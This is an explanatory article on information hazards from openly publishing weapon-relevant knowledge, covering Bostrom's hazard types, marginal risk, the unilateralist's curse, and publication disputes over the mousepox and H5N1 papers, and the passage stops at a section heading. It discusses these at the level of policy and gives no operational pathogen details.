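# Information hazards from openly publishing weapon-relevant knowledge

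## What an information hazard is, and what counts as public knowledge

An information hazard is a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". This is the usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all information about nuclear weapons until officials formally declassified it (Smith and Sandbrink, *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, 2022). Biology has no such blanket rule. Researchers routinely publish work on dangerous pathogens, often for good medical reasons, and anyone else can then write about it online.

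The results of openly publishing weapon-relevant knowledge are hard to judge, as a hypothetical case shows. A woman with no university post, laboratory or security clearance writes a long article about a pathogen that a state once turned into a weapon. She uses histories and journal papers that anyone can read, and posts the article to her personal newsletter without an editor's review. When a subscriber objects, she replies that all the information was already public. The subscriber answers that nobody had put it together before. Both may be right, and how much each point matters depends on how true information does harm and on what "public" means.

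### How true information can do harm

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and four of his types bear on the newsletter article.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard can come from a general idea alone. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even news that somebody has succeeded can help, because others then know it can be done.

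An attention hazard arises when a writer points people to dangerous information that is already available. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless possible methods, and a writer who picks out the most promising ones shortens the search. Well-meant warnings can have this effect. Bostrom observes that the more closely defenders focus their discussion on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary.

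Template hazards, a looser group, involve things that people copy whole, such as a firm's way of organising its work or a bad role model's conduct. An example would be a passage in the newsletter that presented a past weapons programme as a model of good organisation.

The author could therefore delete every technical detail from her article and still leave an idea hazard or an attention hazard behind.

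Bostrom's definition covers only true information, which matters when the author is an amateur. Suppose half of her technical claims are wrong. A reader who trusts them may waste months, or injure himself or people nearby, but these harms come from error and call for a different remedy. The usual remedy for a false claim is a public correction, but a commenter who corrected a false recipe for a weapon would create an information hazard that the original recipe did not. The article can also be hazardous despite its mistakes, because she may have the details wrong and still be right that an attacker would want to know about this pathogen.

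The term also refers to a risk, so it can apply before any harm has happened. A post written for the research group Convergence Analysis gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the post recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard", and it advises against putting the label on all biological research. It also corrects the common misuse of the term to mean only facts that hurt whoever learns them. Bostrom includes such cases (a spoiled film ending is one), but the cases that matter most for weapons involve harm to other people.

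Calling something an information hazard does not settle what to do about it. Bostrom's catalogue does not weigh harms against benefits, and he thought that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, because the benefits may far outweigh the harms. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. His example is *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's memoir of British intelligence, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

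### Degrees of public and restricted knowledge

Information can fall anywhere between public and restricted, though the newsletter author, in their defence, treats these as the only two categories. It is more useful to ask how much money, time, permission or practice a reader needs to get a piece of information.

Access to classified information requires the most permission. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a person may see it only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the particular information. The order applies only to information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, and it forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Most academic biology therefore falls outside the classification system.

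Export controls restrict sending certain technical information abroad without a licence, so a file may be available to customers in one country but not in another. The main US rules for commercial and dual-use technology stop applying to most unclassified material once it is published, and *§ 734.7 Published*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines "published" broadly. It includes material in a journal anyone can subscribe to, in a library open to the public, or on the open internet. The rules still apply to some published encryption software and to certain published files used to manufacture firearms. A companion rule, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), also exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

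Under managed access, holders of sensitive data, methods or tools share them only with users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Holders of medical data have done this for years to protect patients. Smith and Sandbrink describe the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a British collection of records from general practices, whose staff screen applicants, review a research protocol and admit only genuine researchers with trustworthy funders. Some data holders go further and run a researcher's code on the records without letting the researcher see them. A reader must apply and wait, and often needs an institution with a good track record, which the newsletter author does not have. Smith and Sandbrink accept that this requirement may also exclude deserving scientists.

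A paywall is a much weaker barrier, because anyone with money or a library card can get past it without explaining why they want the article. The export rules treat a paywalled paper as published, just like a free web page.

Other information is free to read but hard to obtain because its parts are in different places. In the classic case, a harmless one from 1986, the researcher Don Swanson compared the medical literature on fish oil with that on Raynaud's disease, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. As *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes, Swanson saw that Raynaud's patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump together, and that an ingredient of fish oil reduces both problems. Nobody had published the link. Swanson proposed that fish oil might treat the disease, and medical experiments confirmed this two years later, according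 to *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature*. Swanson called such information "undiscovered public knowledge", which *MKEM*, a later paper on mining medical texts, explains as separately created fragments that together reveal something neither reveals alone. Finding it takes hours of reading, and the reader also has to suspect that two literatures belong together, which is probably harder.

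Getting openly assembled information, such as a review article or an encyclopedia entry, takes a search and perhaps an evening. The newsletter article is in this category, even if some of its sources were behind paywalls or in journals that few people read.

Tacit knowledge does not fit on a scale of secrecy, because nobody can publish all of it. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) describes it as skills and techniques that people cannot readily write down and that they acquire through experience and by working with others. The philosopher Michael Polanyi compared this to apprenticeship, in which the apprentice who watches a master "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including rules that the master could not state (quoted in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*). In *Replication After Collins*, a study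 of psychologists who repeat earlier experiments, a research assistant needed a "strict and cold" manner to put participants under stress, and she learned it by copying her supervisor and practising.

Laboratory protocols have the same limit. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that a written protocol records only part of what its authors know, and that users must adapt it to their own equipment and expertise. Scholars disagree about how much this protects against weapons. Readers need time at the bench to acquire the missing tacit knowledge, preferably beside someone who already has the skill.

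### Dual use, uplift and marginal risk

In security policy, "dual use" refers to legitimate science that someone could misuse to develop prohibited weapons, much as a burglar could use a locksmithing manual. The term covers a great deal of biology. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, found no clear way to separate out a set of facts that could be used only for harm. Findings that look benign may help an attacker, and alarming ones may prompt defenders to prepare.

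Dual-use research of concern is a narrower category. The US National Institutes of Health, as Smith and Sandbrink quote them, use the term for life-science research that can reasonably be expected to produce results that could be "directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety. The newsletter author has done no research, so the label does not strictly fit her article, whatever it contains.

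Marris and colleagues object that the idea of dual use, as people commonly use it, suggests that research passes easily from well-meaning users to malicious ones. They think the danger of research depends on the setting and on everything else the user has to manage. Lewis and colleagues agree at least that the user matters, since information that is hazardous in the hands of a hostile state may be harmless in those of a would-be terrorist who lacks the means to apply it.

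Uplift is how much a source of information, or an AI model, improves a person's ability to do something compared with a stated baseline. An uplift figure means little without that baseline. Suppose sixty beginners try to bake a sourdough loaf. Twenty get no help, and two of them succeed. Twenty get a cookbook, and ten succeed. The last twenty get the cookbook and can also telephone a baker, and fifteen succeed. The uplift from the telephone line is 25 percentage points if the baseline is the cookbook. If the baseline is no help, the figure is 65 points, but 40 of those come from the cookbook.

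*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that organisations working on AI define "uplift" in conflicting ways. A paper from the research institute RAND defines it as any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute used it to mean how much AI might help bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI seldom used the term, and when it did, it meant improvements from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The word also suggests a positive result, although an experiment can equally find that access to AI made no difference or made people perform worse.

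Marginal risk is the risk that a publication or release adds beyond what is already available. A spare key under the doormat adds much less to the risk of burglary when the back door has no lock than when the rest of the house is secure. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for judging AI models by comparing them with existing technologies, including web search. Lewis and colleagues proposed a similar test for biology in 2018, writing that information should count as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available material already gives.

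For the newsletter the calculation is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm if she posts the article − expected harm if she does not

The second term is not zero, because her sources are still available. Uplift affects the first term but does not determine it. An article might help its readers a great deal and add almost no risk if none of them wants to hurt anyone. Even a little help could matter if it reached a reader who wanted to cause harm and was stuck.

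### What assembling public sources adds

The second term may also differ from the first, although the author's defence assumes they are equal. Suppose five bus companies in a rural region each print their own timetable. Someone who merges the five into a single page announces no new departure, but saves every later traveller the time needed to find the timetables, discard the out-of-date ones and line up the rest. Some travellers will also notice a connection that no company advertises. An article drawn from public sources can save its readers the same kinds of work, because its author has already found the sources, judged which to trust and put those in order.

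The US *Executive Order 13526* lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the whole reveals an association or relationship that the items do not reveal separately. It also addresses attention hazards. Before an agency reclassifies information that it has properly declassified and released, it must determine that it can recover the material "without bringing undue attention" to it.

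How much the saved work matters depends on what the reader still lacks. Lewis and colleagues compare dangerous projects to a puzzle in which a piece of information is less hazardous the more of the other pieces remain unknown, and the hardest pieces to find are the most hazardous. The hardest piece may be tacit knowledge, which no newsletter can supply in full. An article that gathered only the easy pieces could save a reader weeks of library research without removing the main obstacle.

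Who checks a text before publication depends on where it is published. A journal article goes to an editor and peer reviewers, and some journals ask reviewers to help identify dual-use risks. Preprint servers, which post research papers before peer review, do briefer checks or none. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68 per cent of these servers screened or moderated articles before posting. On a self-publishing site, the author can usually post at once, and any review under the platform's rules tends to come later.

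Releasing an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download raises the same question about what it adds to existing knowledge. The release is just as irreversible because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, the developer cannot recall the copies.

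## Arguments about when publication adds danger

A publication adds danger only if someone who wants to do harm can do more with it than without it. To judge this in biology, Lewis and colleagues suggest considering who might misuse the information, whether those people could find it themselves, how much of the whole task it covers, and whether it makes up for a resource they lack.

### What a hostile reader lacks

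Adversaries face different obstacles, so a paper that saves a state laboratory a month of work does not help someone who has no laboratory. Even with perfect knowledge, only a state or something like one can build a nuclear weapon, while a single person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Biological projects fall in between, and the obstacle may be money, time, equipment or tacit knowledge.

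Whether adversaries would find the information anyway depends on how skilled they are. If they are unskilled, the danger of publishing also depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose any expert can solve a problem in an afternoon, but only one amateur in a thousand ever solves it. If the only adversaries are three expert teams, publishing the solution saves each team an afternoon, and defenders who had not thought of it may gain much more. If the adversaries are 2,000 amateurs, about two would have found the solution alone, but publication lets all 2,000 read it. For this reason, Lewis and colleagues think easy-to-find information can be safe to share when the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, and risky to share when they are many and unsophisticated.

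Most of the 2,000 may still be unable to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The paper is mainly about AI research, but its framework covers any field. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a publication only by the most capable adversary. A state that could have done the research itself gains little, but many weaker groups could not have done it.

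How much danger a publication adds depends on how much else an attacker is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has five steps and an amateur has a 10 per cent chance of managing each, so the chance of completing all five is one in 100,000. A publication that makes one step certain raises that chance to one in 10,000, which is ten times higher but still very small. If the amateur has already mastered the other four steps, the same publication raises the chance from 10 per cent to 100. Lewis and colleagues add that the hardest part may be an innovation with many ordinary uses, so the paper that helps an attacker most may not mention weapons.

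Information can also replace other resources. A car owner who cannot afford a mechanic gains more from a good repair video than one who can. Similarly, a group short of skilled people gains most from information that lets unskilled people do the work. The danger can also increase after publication, because a technique that is expensive today may be cheap in ten years, and the author cannot take the paper back.

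### Comparing the options with invented numbers

Defenders read publications too, and how much they gain depends on whether a good defence exists and how easily it can be distributed. Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send out the repair over the internet, which is a good reason to disclose flaws once the maker has had time to act. When a researcher described a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the systems building by building. For nuclear weapons there is hardly any defence to improve, and plans for a uranium centrifuge do not help people protect themselves. In biology, publication may favour defence where scientists can develop a treatment in reasonable time, but decades of research have failed to produce a vaccine for some viruses, including HIV.

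The numbers in this example are invented. A research team has a result that would speed up a treatment but might also help an attacker kill a million people. If the team publishes in full, the treatment saves 160 lives, and the probability of an attack rises by one in 10,000, or 100 expected deaths. If it announces the result but gives the method only to researchers it has vetted, fewer laboratories can help develop the treatment, which then saves 120 lives, and the probability of an attack rises by one in 50,000, or 20 expected deaths. Withholding everything saves nobody and adds no risk.

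net lives saved = lives saved by the treatment − (added probability of attack × deaths in an attack)

| Assumption | Publish in full | Publish in part | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | +60 | +100 | 0 |
| Attackers are 80% likely to find the method anyway | +140 | +116 | 0 |
| The treatment saves a tenth as many lives | −84 | −8 | 0 |
| The added probability of attack is ten times higher | −840 | −80 | 0 |

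Partial publication is the best choice on the starting numbers. Full publication becomes better once attackers are more than 50 per cent likely to find the method anyway, because the team would then give up 40 lives to hide something attackers would probably discover. Withholding becomes the best choice if the treatment saves less than a sixth of the lives the team hoped for, or if the added probability of an attack is more than six times the team's estimate. The second possibility is more troubling, because no team has data that would distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000.

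Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about the hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating it. In the example, suppose the team thinks its estimate of the added risk is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The average risk is then about five times the original estimate, so full publication would cause a net loss of 345 lives and partial publication would save only 19. But benefits can also be uncertain. A result might turn out to help stop a pandemic that nobody foresaw, and a team that allows for unlikely disasters should also consider this possibility. The calculation also leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth and better lives, which could outweigh a net loss in security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude these benefits from their framework as well.

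### The unilateralist's curse

The example assumes that one team decides. Often several people hold the same finding, and any of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too much publication even if everyone wants only the common good. Each person estimates the value of publishing with some random error. If publication would do harm, most of them will see that, but the person who most overestimates its value may think it beneficial and publish. The outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to lie further above the true value in larger groups. Winners of auctions tend to overpay for the same reason.

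If each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 authors decide independently and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly publishing, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64 per cent. The chance of publication is 23 per cent with five authors and over 99 per cent with 100. None of these authors is reckless, since each judges correctly 19 times out of 20.

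The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all 20 authors rely on the same review, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a wrongful publication is only 5 per cent. Real groups probably fall between these extremes. They also have motives to publish that the model leaves out, and these may raise the 5 per cent. For example, Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom give tenure for work that researchers choose not to publish.

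Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy let a security elite control nuclear policy. They worked out the mechanism and published it, accepting that this might help other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

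They propose three kinds of remedy. First, the people who have the finding can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although they may not know who else has it, and sharing the evidence may itself disclose what they are deciding whether to publish. Failing that, each can lower their own estimate of the finding's value, as a sensible bidder does at an auction, by asking what it is probably worth if everyone else has judged it too dangerous to publish. In one version of the model, a person who alone has the finding should publish if they estimate its value at anything above zero, but one of four people who have it should publish only if their estimate exceeds the typical error.

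The last remedy is to keep one's own opinion but defer to others when acting. People can follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. A majority vote among the 20 authors would reduce the chance of a wrongful publication to below one in a billion, provided their errors were independent. If each author instead consulted a different outsider, equally reliable and independent, and published only when the outsider agreed, the group's risk would fall from 64 per cent to about 5 per cent.

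Deference can also suppress sound work. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether following their principle would have done good in the past, because much of what people now count as progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. A blog post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that fear of punishment, loyalty and the habit of conforming already hold people back enough. It makes a partial exception for weapons technology, saying that caution is right there but that well-meaning people acting alone are probably not much of the problem.

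Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may be more likely to remember lone actors who succeeded than those who failed, and that the curse may once have been useful because it offset too much obedience. Their model also applies to vetoes. If any one of 20 reviewers can block a sound paper, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the paper has a 64 per cent chance of being blocked. A journal that gave each of its security advisers a veto to keep dangerous papers out would therefore also make it more likely that sound papers are blocked.

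Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule can pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials are designed to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and areas with little regulation, where no later stage will catch a mistake. Posting a dangerous method online fits this description well.

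### The case for openness

Smith and Sandbrink expect more openness in most biological research to improve the world's ability to handle biological threats, because other scientists can access, check and reuse the results. They are concerned about a small subset of research. Withholding information has downsides even there. In a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish discuss these downsides alongside the risks of sharing.

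Crawford and colleagues divide the risks of sharing by whether the information is an idea or a practical detail, and by whether the reader is malicious or careless. Careless readers deserve more attention than they usually get. In 1997 a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the government had refused permission to introduce it as pest control, and the authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in. Crawford and colleagues also worry about warnings from people with little standing, because readers who find the first version of an argument foolish may dismiss a better one later.

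The most direct harm from withholding findings is slower defence. Scientists cannot design a vaccine against something they have not heard about, and a laboratory that does not know a microbe is unusually dangerous will not tighten its precautions. Lewis and colleagues also note that censorship may drive worrying research underground.

Errors, including mistaken claims of danger, also last longer when few people can check them. For example, the discoverers of a supposedly new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence, and other laboratories eventually found that the threat was smaller than reported. Secrecy meant to protect the public can prolong a false alarm or hide a danger that the discoverers have underrated.

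Openness also lets outsiders object. Crawford and colleagues describe a graduate student who told other scientists about her laboratory's plans in 1972 and learned of possible dangers that the laboratory had not fully considered. A larger case is that of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had spent years working towards the technology, published a warning that such organisms might escape immune defences and spread uncontrolled. Two of the 38 wrote on the website Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. The warning reached well-meaning scientists who might otherwise have made the organisms, and it gave attackers little help because the technology was at least a decade away. The balance may be less favourable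 when attackers could use a published finding immediately.

Suppression may also fail, especially if it comes late. Adversaries learn which approaches experts fear from a public quarrel over whether a paper should have appeared, as Lewis and colleagues point out, and the quarrel gives notoriety to scientists who want it. Drawing attention to information by trying to suppress it is often called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to remove photographs of her house from a collection made them famous. Crawford and colleagues say that only one or two people had opened them before. But they support the effect with examples, which are a poor guide to how often it happens because nobody hears about successful suppression.

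Even a modest effect can change a decision. In the third row of the table, where the treatment saves few lives, withholding leads to eight fewer expected deaths than partial publication. If an attempt to withhold attracted attention and so added ten expected deaths, partial publication would be better. This is a reason to decide early, ideally before anyone does the experiment, as Lewis and colleagues recommend. It is also a reason to match measures to the danger, an approach that *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a paper from August 2026, favours over blanket restrictions.

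### Complaints about reticence in biosecurity

Some people who work on preventing biological catastrophes think their field has become too reluctant to share information. Crawford and colleagues complain that people shut down discussions by calling "Info hazard!", sometimes even when the information is already available. The person who raises the objection cannot explain it, because the explanation might be hazardous too.

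Several of the eleven biosecurity experts interviewed in *Anonymous answers*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, agree. One found it hard, on entering the field, even to define the problem because nobody would state it. Another says that a few people have gained a great deal of influence by using worries about information hazards. The reasoning this expert could check contained too many mistakes to justify trusting these people that much, and their threat assessments may contain serious errors that no outsider can find. A third points out that secrecy keeps some of what governments know about dangerous sequences from the people who screen synthetic DNA orders to stop attackers.

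According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers testing whether AI helps with laboratory work often use harmless tasks instead of dangerous ones because of legal limits and information hazards. The report says the resulting lack of evidence makes estimates of AI's biological and chemical risks even more uncertain.

Commenting on the forum post, Gregory Lewis, the lead author of the 2018 framework, replied that information hazards are often not the main reason for discretion. Biosecurity involves powerful interests and political sensitivities, and a clumsy newcomer can discredit a good idea or offend the officials who would have to carry it out. He also thinks the existing experts cover the subject fairly well, and has often found that someone was already trying an idea he had thought new. One of the post's authors answered that a mature, bureaucratic hierarchy is not good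 evidence of competence.

Other experts whom 80,000 Hours interviewed defend caution more directly. One is irritated by colleagues who find an alarming paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it. Another asks whether the listener can act on the information and keep it private, and if not, thinks hard before sharing it. Both would still let information reach the people who need it, which answers part of the complaint, because a vaccine designer can be briefed privately. But private briefings do little to help the expert who wants to know whether the field's leading figures are right, since those figures would decide who is briefed.

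The eleven selected interviews and the forum thread show that experienced people disagree about where to draw the line, but they cannot show how common either problem is. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND, notes that institutions lack clear guidance on the matter, which probably makes agreement harder.

### "It is already public"

The newsletter author in the previous section defended her article by saying that all of it was already public. An expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours makes a stronger version of this argument. The expert argues that adversaries able to use advances in biotechnology can read the literature themselves, so discussing a theoretical possibility gives them no new ideas. Less skilled adversaries, in the expert's view, may get a new idea but will find it very hard to use. The argument works well for both groups,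 but it leaves out the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who could use the information but have not found it or have not thought to look. It therefore depends on there being almost no such people, which is a question of fact.

Attention hazards are the clearest problem for the newsletter author's defence, because pointing people to information can add danger even when the information is already public. Lewis and colleagues report that when the Geneva Protocol of 1925 renounced biological weapons, Japan took it as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and began its own programme. They say American worries about bioterrorism later had a similar effect on al-Qaeda, though nobody had leaked a technique in either case. By contrast, one of the experts in 80,000 Hours' collection thinks an honest public account of the cost, the delays and the likelihood of getting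 caught would put people off, whereas exciting stories about garage-built plagues inspire them. If so, the way an article presents public information could affect whether it increases or reduces the danger.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), an experiment on whether AI chatbots help beginners with biology, describes its own findings as a potential attention hazard. The authors still published the overall results, without operational detail, arguing that hiding the results would leave policymakers unaware of a fast-changing risk.

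The defence that information was already public faces a separate problem when an article assembles scattered sources. Suppose an article combines five public facts, and a reader had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one. Each fact alone is close to common knowledge for this reader, but the chance of finding all five is only 59 per cent, and the reader would still have to connect them. The staff of the *Progressive* did this kind of work when they pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb.

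The newsletter author might answer that her article still adds only a little to what others have written, which would count in her favour under Lewis and colleagues' test of what information adds to widely available material. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this. They want researchers to ask what choice they would like the whole field to make, because small contributions add up. If 35 authors in turn each cut an attacker's remaining work by 2 per cent, together they halve it, though each can truthfully say that their own article made almost no difference. Lewis and colleagues' test better measures what a single article does, but a platform or journal that applies it to one submission at a time could approve all 35.

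The defence is therefore strongest when earlier authors have already combined the same material and many people have read the result. If her article is the first to combine it, the subscriber who objected has the better argument, even though every source in it was public.

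## Case studies of disputed biology papers, 2001 to 2018

People deciding how to handle a worrying paper do not have figures like those in the previous section's table. Four disputes between 2001 and 2018 show how authors, editors and governments made these decisions without them. Papers on mousepox and horsepox were published in full, researchers withheld part of their data from a report on botulinum toxin, and two papers on bird flu included methods sections that had almost been removed before publication.

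### Mousepox, 2001

Researchers in Australia altered the mousepox virus while looking for a way to control mice, a serious farm pest there. The altered virus killed even mice vaccinated against the ordinary kind. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed about 30 per cent of the people it infected before a vaccination campaign eradicated it. Critics feared that someone who obtained smallpox could change it in a similar way and defeat the vaccine.

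The Australian government thought publication was the safer course, and the paper appeared in full. According to Lewis and colleagues, the government mainly wanted to prevent accidents, since another laboratory might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. Critics replied that information about manipulating such a deadly virus could only endanger the public. A second research group at the same institution thought nobody should have attempted the work because the result was predictable. If the result was predictable, a skilled adversary learned little from the paper, but well-informed virologists also needed the warning less than the government supposed.

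Some experts later credited the paper with encouraging work on smallpox drugs, because it suggested that a vaccine alone would not be enough. Lewis and colleagues are more doubtful. They think the result gave a motivated attacker a large part of the knowledge needed, and that the argument for raising the alarm has to be stronger than usual because the worst case threatens civilisation. Removing the methods would probably have achieved little, because much of the hazard lay in the general idea, which any useful warning would have had to include.

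Disputes over the mousepox paper and a few similar ones also led to new institutions. In 2004 the US National Research Council recommended ways to review experiments of this kind, and the US government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that faced its hardest case in 2011.

### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012: the American advice

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people whose infections laboratories had confirmed. It did not spread easily from person to person, and virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) each produced a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how influenza might behave in people. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical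 Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and his colourful language caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials.

Critics worried that a terrorist or a hostile state could repeat the work from a published description, or that a less careful laboratory might copy the experiment and accidentally let the virus escape. The researchers and their supporters answered that health officials who knew which changes to look for could spot a dangerous strain early, and that scientists could test vaccines and drugs against it before a pandemic began. In an exchange published in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011), the virologist Vincent Racaniello added that the best follow-up experiments often come from unknown scientists, whom restricted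 access would probably shut out.

Fouchier and two colleagues also argued that people with bad intentions did not need their paper, because the methods were already in print. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, replies that putting scattered material together adds something. But he says the reader may still fail without the organisation and management that such projects depend on.

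Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, whose editors referred it to NIH, and NIH passed it to the advisory board. The board also reviewed Kawaoka's paper, which he had sent to *Nature*. Its advice was not binding. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (20 December 2011), the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out "the methodological and other details that could enable replication" by people seeking to do harm. It also asked for fuller explanations of the purpose of the research and the safety precautions. Some later accounts wrongly say that the board opposed publication altogether.

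The board was unanimous, and its members explained their reasoning in a January 2012 article, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints. They judged the potential harm from full publication to be unusually large and greater than the benefits, and they called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. They still thought the world should know that the virus could acquire this ability, so that governments could prepare for it.

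Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, as one member put it in CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The journal editors would consider leaving out the details only if influenza researchers and health officials who needed them could get them some other way. This required a system of managed access, which the US government began trying to design.

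The World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva in February to discuss the problem. They read the full and shortened versions under tight security and concluded that publishing the shortened versions was not workable for these two papers. No system existed for deciding who should receive the missing details, and nobody could create one quickly across so many countries and legal systems. Some participants thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details anyway, since the methods were not new. The group preferred full publication, after a public explanation and a review of laboratory safety. Some members were directly involved in the work, so the meeting was not a wholly independent check on the board, but the lack of a system for sharing the details was an obstacle regardless of their involvement.

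### Why the board changed its advice

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The board also warned against adding any information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

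Since December, the members had received revised papers that clarified the results. They had also learned that ferrets that caught Fouchier's modified virus through the air did not die, which made it look less dangerous than many people had assumed. The majority concluded that the papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term. New, still unpublished data on the virus in the wild suggested that the findings would be more useful for surveillance than the board had thought. Members also feared that countries would share less with the United States if it seemed to be withholding useful health information. They also heard a classified security briefing, but outsiders cannot judge how much it influenced them.

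The six dissenters thought the revised paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted its benefits. A virus in nature might evolve differently from one in a laboratory, so health officials who concentrated on the laboratory changes could miss more important ones. The dissenters also thought existing surveillance was too poor to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

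The formal findings explain the change mainly in terms of risks and benefits. Board member Ken Berns gave a more practical explanation in the 2012 news feature *One Study, Two Paths*. He said the government "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency was willing to run one. The board's later report, *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (NSABB, 2012), partly supports him. It records that members asked about the system at the March meeting and learned that officials had not found one.

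Both explanations are probably right. In December the board was choosing a form of partial publication that would still give vetted researchers the methods. By March that option did not exist, and a shortened paper would have kept the details from vaccine designers as well as attackers. That removed most of the benefit that made partial publication the best choice in the previous section's example. In its March findings, the board asked the government to create a managed-access system for future papers, and a 2025 paper in *Science* used one.

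The board wrote in its November report that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". Experts disagreed even about how deadly the natural virus was. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes virologist Peter Palese's argument that the official death rate was too high because it left out people with few or no symptoms. Board member Michael Osterholm and a colleague replied that surveys of people's blood for signs of past infection supported a rate of 30 to 80 per cent. Enemark points out that a lower rate would have weakened both sides' arguments, because a milder virus makes a poorer weapon but there is also less to gain from preparing for it.

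### Bird flu and the Dutch export licence

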